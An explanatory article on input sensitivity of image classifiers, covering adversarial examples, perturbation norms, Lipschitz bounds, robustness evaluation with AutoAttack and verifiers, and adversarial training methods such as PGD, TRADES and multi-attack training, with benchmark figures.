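# Adversarial training and Lipschitz regularization for making neural networks less sensitive to input perturbations

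## What is input sensitivity, and how is it measured?

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Most research on it uses image classifiers, which take a list of pixel values as input and output a score for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights until the correct class tends to score highest on a large set of labelled images. It does not directly limit how fast the scores change as the input moves away from those images, and in practice they change fast. A carefully chosen change to an image can flip the prediction even when a human viewer would not notice the change.

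Two families of training methods reduce this sensitivity. Adversarial training uses inputs that an attack has altered to increase the network's error, and Lipschitz regularization penalizes or bounds how fast the output can change as the input changes. How much one can conclude about a network trained either way depends on which of several quantities one measures.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

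Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the study of such alterations to two independent groups, one of them in computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, asked how an attacker might get a malicious file past a learned detector. Their attacker starts with a file that the detector flags and alters it by gradient descent on the detector's score, staying within a maximum distance of the original. The PDF detectors they tested used keyword counts, and the attacker could only add keywords because removing objects tends to corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions got past a linear detector almost every time, and an attacker with no access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute detector on 100 files. The method applied to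 any classifier with a differentiable score, including neural networks, while earlier work had covered only linear classifiers and a restricted class of others.

The second group worked on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has slightly altered to make a network give a wrong output.

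Szegedy and colleagues also found that the examples carry over between networks, though less strongly than some later summaries suggest. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Images altered to fool one network raised the other's error rate to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from a typical 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The weakness therefore does not come only from the particular data a network was trained on.

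### Budgets and norms

"Slightly" needs a number. Write x for the input and δ for the change, so that the altered input is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ that the attacker may use, and size depends on a choice of norm. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

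A common benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

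The two budgets permit different changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single colour value by the full 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and ε. Croce and colleagues chose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, and they describe robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a small rotation of a picture can exceed either budget while leaving the content obvious.

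### Why a chosen change differs from random noise

It may seem odd that a network which copes with grainy photographs should fail on a change too small to notice. The arithmetic of a very simple model explains most of it. Take a score that is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and let every weight be either +1/√3072 or −1/√3072, which is about 0.018 in size. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. Each of these moves shifts the score by less than 0.0006. But all 3,072 shifts point the same way, so together they come to

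(8/255) × 3072 × (1/√3072) = (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

If a coin flip instead decides the sign of each move, the shifts mostly cancel. The total change in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of 8/255, or about 0.03. That typical change is 55 times smaller than before, even though each pixel value moves just as far. For random signs to change the score by a typical 1.74, each value would have to move by 1.74, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

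Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this adding-up as the main cause of adversarial examples. Others had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and his coauthors argued nearly the reverse, that networks behave too much like weighted sums. Their cleanest evidence comes from a model that really is one, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It made 1.6% errors on ordinary digits and 99% errors after a sign-aligned change with ε = 0.25. (That is a large budget, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.)

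Measurements on neural networks show the same gap between adversarial and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy on digits to 0% with adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Training with random noise also gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random ±ε added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

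### Does sensitivity grow with the size of the input?

In the weighted-sum example, the effect of an aligned change grows with the square root of the number of inputs, d. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that it would grow in proportion to d if the average weight stayed the same. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that the average weight gets smaller as d increases. Before training, engineers fill a network with random weights, and they use smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs so that signals keep a steady strength from layer to layer. A typical weight is about 1/√d, so the total effect is ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d, which is the formula in the example above.

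Extending this from one neuron to a deep network requires the input gradient. This is the list of derivatives of some output quantity with respect to each input value, and it gives the weights of the straight-line approximation to the network near one input. Writing 𝓛 for the training loss (a number that is high when the network does badly), the largest increase in the loss under a small ℓ∞ budget is approximately

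ε × ‖∇𝓛(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. For an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length of the gradient takes the place of that sum. "First-order vulnerability" is vulnerability as this approximation estimates it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that first-order vulnerability grows in proportion to √d at initialization for a broad class of networks, including fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. The derivative of an output with respect to one input is a sum over all the paths that connect them, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. The usual initialization scales the weights to exactly offset the number of paths, so the Euclidean length of each class score's gradient depends neither on d nor on the layout of the layers. As the number of coordinates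 grows, each coordinate of the gradient therefore shrinks like 1/√d, and the sum of their absolute values grows like √d. Vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks grows at the same rate if the ℓ2 budget also grows with √d, which is needed for a fair comparison across image sizes because a fixed change per pixel has a greater total length in a larger image. The proof assumes random, independent weights and does not cover networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that skip layers.

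Trained weights are neither random nor independent, so the team also measured trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on clean pictures did not depend on size, but the gradient norm still grew with √d after training, and vulnerability rose with it. They then repeated the training with attacks from projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps to raise the loss while staying within the perturbation budget. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on size until it nearly disappeared, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

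This is good evidence that large inputs make an ordinarily trained network more fragile, but it also suggests that the fragility is not an unavoidable result of large inputs. However, the attacks in the image-size experiment changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, roughly a fortieth of the 8/255 that RobustBench uses, and a straight-line approximation is most accurate for such small changes. The gradients were also much larger on test pictures than on training pictures, so a network that seems insensitive on its training data may be more sensitive on new data.

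### Gradient, Lipschitz constant and margin

A gradient describes a single point. The network may be flat at x and steep a short distance away, in which case a small gradient at x gives false comfort. The Lipschitz constant removes this gap by taking the worst case over a whole region. For a network whose scores form the vector F(x), it is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

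holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. That is the global constant. The local constant at x is the smallest number that works for pairs of inputs within some small distance of x, so it can never exceed the global one and may be far below it. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the link to the gradient: for a differentiable function with one output, on a region without holes or dents (a convex one), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the region. For the weighted sum above, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the local and global constants agree. The value is 1 if one measures input changes in ℓ2 and √3072 ≈ 55 if one measures them in ℓ∞.

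Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. Szegedy and colleagues computed one in 2013 by calculating the most each layer can stretch a change in its input. For AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, the bounds on its eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is nearly 800,000, even without the network's normalization layers. A bound this large allows for severe fragility but doesn't prove it, because a single change to the input may not be stretched by the maximum at every layer. A small enough bound, however, guarantees that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget.

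How small is small enough depends on the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class y and the highest other score:

m(x) = F(x, y) − max F(x, c), over all classes c other than y.

The prediction is correct while the margin m(x) is positive, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. The distance from x to the nearest adversarial example is roughly the margin divided by the norm of its gradient at x. Dividing by a Lipschitz constant of the margin instead gives a distance within which no attack can succeed, and some networks use this guarantee to certify their predictions.

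Only the ratio of the margin to the gradient or Lipschitz constant matters here. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the margin, the gradient and the Lipschitz constant by ten, but doesn't change any predictions or adversarial examples. A report that training has lowered a network's Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret unless it also gives the margins, because training may have shrunk them too.

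### Three kinds of accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It measures how many inputs are safe, which gradients, Lipschitz constants and standard accuracy (the share of unperturbed test inputs classified correctly) do not. Croce and colleagues explain that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on it.

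Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. To measure it, one runs an attack on each test input and counts the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the input is certainly not robust. If it finds none, the input may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Biggio and colleagues met this difficulty in their first experiments, where neural networks looked much more secure than other PDF detectors. The networks' score was almost flat over large regions, so gradient descent stalled. When the team added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, the attack worked on the networks too.

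*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which a published CIFAR-10 network produced such large scores that computer arithmetic rounded nearly every coordinate of the loss gradient to zero. PGD then had no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack effective.

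Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, which has become the usual test suite. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far;
- the same method with a different objective, which divides a gap between two scores by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
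- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the network's output.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was exhaustive. RobustBench uses it as the standard evaluation but excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimization loop, because these features tend to make attacks fail without making the network much more robust. AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it to test robustness on 1,024 validation images per model.

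Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the result. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The proof often comes from a verifier, a program that analyses the trained network.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) frames the problem in terms of the lowest margin that any permitted perturbation can produce. An attack gives an upper bound on this minimum, since the margin of any perturbed input it finds must be at least as large. A verifier computes a lower bound. The input is provably safe if the lower bound is positive, and provably unsafe if the attack reaches a negative margin. Otherwise, its status is unknown.

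Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report all three accuracies for a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network misclassified 20.79% of the test images without an attack, and AutoAttack caused errors on another 10.82%. The verifier proved 65.08% safe. For the remaining 3.31%, AutoAttack found no error but the verifier could not prove safety. True robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 65.08% and 68.39%, depending on how many of the unresolved images are safe.

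The width of this bracket varies between networks. The networks below were all trained to be easy to verify. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are reduced versions of ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs.

| Source | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
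| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| Melis and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |
| De Palma (mean of six runs) | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 points |

Brackets this narrow are not typical of networks in general. Croce and colleagues left certified figures out of RobustBench because these figures often greatly understate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the network is fragile, or only that the proof method was too weak to verify its robustness.

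### Training and checking

Attacks and verifiers evaluate a network after training, when its weights no longer change. Some of the same computations are used during training too. PGD generates examples for adversarial training as well as testing the finished network, and some training methods use bounds from verifiers. Running PGD during training, however many times, proves nothing about how the network will handle a new image, and running a verifier after training doesn't make the network more robust.

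Brau and colleagues classify the main methods by whether they make a network more robust and whether they certify its robustness. Adversarial training makes a network more robust without certifying it, while formal verification certifies a network without changing it. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do both, because training produces the margins and the known constant converts each margin into a guarantee. They also stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may resist every perturbation within the budget even if there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because an exact formula gives the distance from any input to the nearest point where the prediction flips, but that distance may be tiny.

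## How does adversarial training reduce sensitivity?

Adversarial training replaces the training images with versions altered by an attack on the network in its current state, and the network learns to classify those. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a one-step attack in 2014. Most later work builds on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues defined what such training should achieve before asking how to compute it.

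### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over images x and labels y:

min_θ E[ 𝓛(θ, x, y) ].

Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} 𝓛(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of permitted changes, such as all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The inner level holds the weights fixed and searches S for the change that most increases the loss on one image, as an attack does. The outer level adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

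Solving the inner problem exactly could prove that the network is robust on a given image. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), p stays above one half under every permitted change, so the image has no adversarial example within the budget.

Adversarial training reduces sensitivity because its objective penalizes large input gradients. For a small ℓ∞ budget ε, the inner maximum is roughly the ordinary loss plus the first-order vulnerability, ε × ‖∇ₓ𝓛‖₁. Adversarial training minimizes this sum rather than the ordinary loss alone, and measured input gradients do shrink. With a larger budget, the inner maximum also depends on steep regions that the gradient at x does not reflect.

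### One training step

Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem approximately with PGD. Their CIFAR-10 recipe, with pixel values from 0 to 255, used ε = 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps. For each image in a batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Random start. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Gradient sign step. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Raise each value by 2 if its derivative is positive and lower it by 2 if negative.
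3. Projection. Move any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. If the original value was 100, the permitted range is 92 to 108, so a step from 107 to 109 ends at 108.
4. Repetition. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all, with a fresh gradient each time.
5. Weight update. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final altered image, average it over the batch, and take an ordinary training step.

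In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

x^{t+1} = Π( x^t + α × sign(∇ₓ𝓛(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel value by 14, and the permitted range is 16 wide, so from a random start PGD can reach a given end of the range seven times out of eight. One start per image is enough, because the image gets a new one in the next pass through the data. The price is eight gradient computations per batch where ordinary training needs one.

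### Why the gradient at the altered image can update the weights

Step 5 treats the altered image as an ordinary training image, and it isn't obvious that this is valid. The goal is to lower the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max_δ 𝓛(θ, x + δ, y), but the update ignores the fact that the worst δ changes when the weights change.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, says when one may ignore it. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single δ* attains the maximum, then

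∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ 𝓛(θ, x + δ*, y).

Since δ* is already the best choice, its small shift has a negligible effect on the maximum, and only the direct effect of the weights remains. For example, let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2. The best δ is θ, so φ(θ) = θ²/2, with derivative θ. Differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the maximum.

Without the condition that only one δ attains the maximum, a gradient descent step can increase the worst-case loss. For example, let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains the maximum. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so gradient descent lowers θ, which increases φ. Mądry and colleagues state their corollary for any maximizer, but their proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

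Real networks violate other conditions of the theorem. ReLU units are not differentiable at zero, and PGD finds a local maximum that may not be the global one. To handle local maxima, Mądry and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, confined to a region where the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem applies to that attacker, so the update still makes some progress. The better argument for the method is probably that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs.

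### The attack gives only a lower bound

Whatever change δ̂ the attack returns, it is one of the permitted changes, so

𝓛(θ, x + δ̂, y) ≤ max_{δ ∈ S} 𝓛(θ, x + δ, y).

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) describes PGD training as minimizing a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Most of the later difficulty with guarantees arises because reducing a lower bound need not reduce the worst-case loss itself. The training loss can fall because the network has become more stable or because the attack has become worse at finding harmful changes, and the loss value alone can't distinguish the two. Minimizing an upper bound would avoid this problem, and *CTBENCH* defines certified training as replacing the inner maximum with an upper bound.

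Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD gets close to the true maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of a few test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the endpoints were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist.

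Random restarts can't rule out a more damaging perturbation that the attack missed. In 3,072 dimensions, a region half as wide as the set of allowed perturbations in every dimension fills only 1/2³⁰⁷² of that set's volume. If gradient steps from outside the region don't lead into it, 100,000 random starts will almost certainly miss it.

The adversarially trained networks made more errors when the attack searched more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.0% under seven-step projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in training, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one starting point to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starting points.

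### The first results

Adversarially trained networks were far more robust than ordinary ones. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

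The MNIST network was small enough for the team to inspect its weights. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter only rescales the image and, together with the ReLU, sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so a dark pixel can change by 0.3 without crossing the threshold, and the change doesn't reach the next layer. Adversarial training thus removed the network's sensitivity to such changes. When the team built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

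The thresholding solution also depends on the maximum perturbation size used in training. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply when the attack slightly exceeded that limit of ε = 0.3.

Network capacity also matters, because a boundary that keeps whole boxes of permitted images on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates only the original images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised standard accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

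### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Seven attack steps per update are expensive, so it is tempting to use one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the sign-aligned change of Goodfellow and colleagues, computed from the gradient of the loss:

x + ε × sign(∇ₓ𝓛(θ, x, y)).

If the loss were linear across the whole perturbation budget, this would give the exact inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues tried it on their wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and it failed badly.

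| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified them more accurately (95.1%) than clean images (90.3%), which is a warning sign in itself. PGD made it misclassify every test image. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and its changes vary so little that a network can learn to recognize them and infer the label from them. Researchers call this label leaking. The loss FGSM finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and here the gap was large. Training had changed the loss surface so that the gradient at x pointed toward a harmless change, while harmful changes remained elsewhere in the budget.

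With smaller perturbation budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD reach nearly the same point, so single-step training works. Later researchers found that with larger budgets, single-step training tends to fail suddenly. Accuracy under PGD climbs for many epochs, then falls to almost zero within one or two. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

Two papers from 2020 proposed fixes for single-step training. *Fast is better than free* starts FGSM from a random point, regularly checks accuracy under PGD on a few training images, and stops training when that accuracy drops sharply. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* adds a penalty that keeps the gradient at x aligned with the gradient at a random nearby point, so that the straight-line approximation remains usable. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the networks from these papers reach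 43.21% and 43.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the network from Mądry and colleagues, which has a much larger architecture, reaches 44.04%. Single-step training with these fixes can therefore come close to the original multi-step result, although both networks have lower standard accuracy (83.34% and 79.84%, against 87.14%).

Another remedy is to use the stronger attack only at the end of training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an image transformer on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, first for 200 passes on shrunken images with one attack step, then for 20 passes on full-size images with three. It reached 52.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Using three steps in both phases gave the same accuracy but doubled the computation. Using one step in both phases gave 50.6%, so robustness fell slightly but did not collapse. This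 fits the earlier observation about small budgets, since 4/255 is half the usual CIFAR-10 value.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked test images typically peaks soon after the first learning rate cut and then declines by several points, while accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise. In ordinary training, engineers can often keep going long after the network fits its training images, with little harm to its accuracy on new ones. The attack still works during robust overfitting, and PGD can measure the decline. The network learns to resist changes to its training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to other images.

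*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) documented the effect and showed that stopping training at the peak recovers most of the lost robustness. Its network, trained with plain PGD and early stopping, has 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, over nine points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues, though it is also wider. A common way to find the peak is to set aside 1,024 training images, test the network on them with 40-step PGD after every pass through the training data, and keep the best version.

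More data can reduce overfitting more thoroughly than early stopping. In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same transformer for 1,000 passes on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million synthetic ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With real images only, it reached 77.16% standard accuracy and 56.85% under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the images were synthetic, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%, and Wu and colleagues could skip early stopping and use the last version of the network. The experiment compares final results and does not trace the decline during training, but a 17-point gain from data alone is hard to explain unless the network had badly overfitted the 50,000 real images.

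Label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less than full confidence to the correct class, also helps a little. In the transformer trained mostly on synthetic images, a smoothing value of 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.52% to 71.07%.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

A network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may have misclassified the image to begin with, or the attack may have flipped a correct prediction. The min-max objective puts both into a single loss. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each its own term. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, give the objective in this form, apart from the name of the weight β:

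min_θ E[ CE(y, f(x)) + β × max_{δ ∈ S} KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ].

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities. The accuracy term, CE, is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The stability term, KL, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The stability term does not use the true label, so if a network outputs the same wrong probabilities for every perturbation within the budget, the accuracy term penalizes the error, but the stability term is zero.

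Near x, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀF(x)δ, where F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities change when each pair of pixels changes together. The gradient of this expression is zero at δ = 0, so a gradient attack that started exactly at x would not move. Implementations therefore start the inner problem from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

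On RobustBench, TRADES has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, nine points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture. The TRADES network was trained with a marginally smaller perturbation budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255. The objective should not get all the credit for the improvement. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 53.42%, though with a wider network, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* argued that early stopping could match almost all the improvements from newer objectives.

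Increasing β, the weight on stability, should trade standard accuracy for robustness, but how well it does so depends on the network. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 for their transformer, standard accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, as expected. Accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, peaking at 71.31% for β = 3 and ending at 70.69% for β = 6, perhaps because the synthetic data had already supplied most of what the network could learn.

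Wei and colleagues object that most training attacks maximize cross-entropy, which can raise the loss without changing the predicted class. They call such changes pseudo-attacks. Their alternative takes one step along the direction in which F(x) is largest, to distort the whole list of probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 image, F(x) has 3,072 rows and columns, but the same direction can be recovered from a 10 × 10 matrix with one row per class. The derivation has two weak points. It finds the best direction for a fixed Euclidean length, but the algorithm uses only the signs of that direction's coordinates. Also, ½ δᵀF(x)δ has the same value for δ and −δ, so the formula doesn't show which of the two moves the image away from its correct class.

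### The best accuracies under attack

Mądry and colleagues' network now ranks 79th on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The top network is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network from 2024 that was trained with 300 million synthetic images and has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

*MeanSparse* (2024) ranks just below the leading network despite a higher accuracy under AutoAttack. It adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Adding this operation to the leading network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operation lowered accuracy to 73.10%, erasing the gain. The same happened in RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a version of the data with 100 classes, where accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

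Two results outside the leaderboard are higher. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 with a larger transformer, using TRADES with ten attack steps and 10,000 passes through the data. On ImageNet at 4/255, Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% with a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion captioned web images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the whole leaderboard in July 2026 and found no entry newer than 2024. The best ImageNet model there is again a MeanSparse network, at 62.12%. It scored 59.56% before the MeanSparse operation was added, and given what happened on the CIFAR datasets, the lower figure seems safer.

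| Network | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, on RobustBench | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-94-16, first on RobustBench | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L, in Bunzel's survey | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

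These appear to be the highest published figures as of late 2026. Even the best CIFAR-10 network loses about 21 points under attack.

### Training against several attacks at once

Each network in the table was trained against one kind of change, but some of the protection carries over to others. The ImageNet network of Wang, Li and colleagues was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, yet it had 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75 for the sum of all pixel changes. The best earlier ℓ∞-trained network had 56.2% and 33.8%.

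Blur, fog and compression artefacts are harder for adversarial training to cover, because they change many pixels by large amounts in a structured way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured how training against one attack affects resistance to another. Their 21 attacks included three norm-bounded ones and 17 "semantic" ones such as snow, fog and JPEG compression. They fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three passes against individual attacks in sequence and recorded the change in accuracy under the others. Norm-bounded training helped against most semantic attacks, but most semantic training reduced norm-bounded robustness. The sum of the changes over all pairs of attacks was negative. Training on one pixel-distorting attack lowered accuracy even under that same attack.

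They explain the damage by how far the weights move. Let R be the average worst-case loss over two attacks, and suppose the network has trained on the first and now trains on the second, moving its weights by Δθ. Approximately,

change in R ≤ −‖∇R‖ × ‖Δθ‖ × cos ψ + ½ λ‖Δθ‖²,

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient for the second attack, and λ is the largest curvature of R. The first term is the benefit, and it grows in proportion to the distance moved. The second is the harm, and it grows with the square of that distance. R is therefore safe as long as

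‖Δθ‖ < 2‖∇R‖ cos ψ / λ.

When the two attacks require conflicting changes, cos ψ is small and the safe distance is short, which is a reason to switch between attacks often.

A network can be trained against several attacks by computing every attack at every step and averaging the gradients, but the computation grows with the number of attacks, and attacks with naturally large losses dominate the average. Choosing one attack at random per step takes less computation, but the weights can still drift too far if the same attack comes up several times in a row.

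Wang, Wei and colleagues treat the choice of which attack to train on as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must work out which slot machine pays best while playing. Each attack has a score with two parts. The first is a reward for how fast the logarithm of the loss under that attack has been falling, plus an estimate of how training on it has affected the losses under the others. Using logarithms keeps attacks with large losses from dominating. The second is a bonus for attacks that training has rarely used, to keep their estimates up to date. Training uses attacks with higher scores more often and computes only one attack per step.

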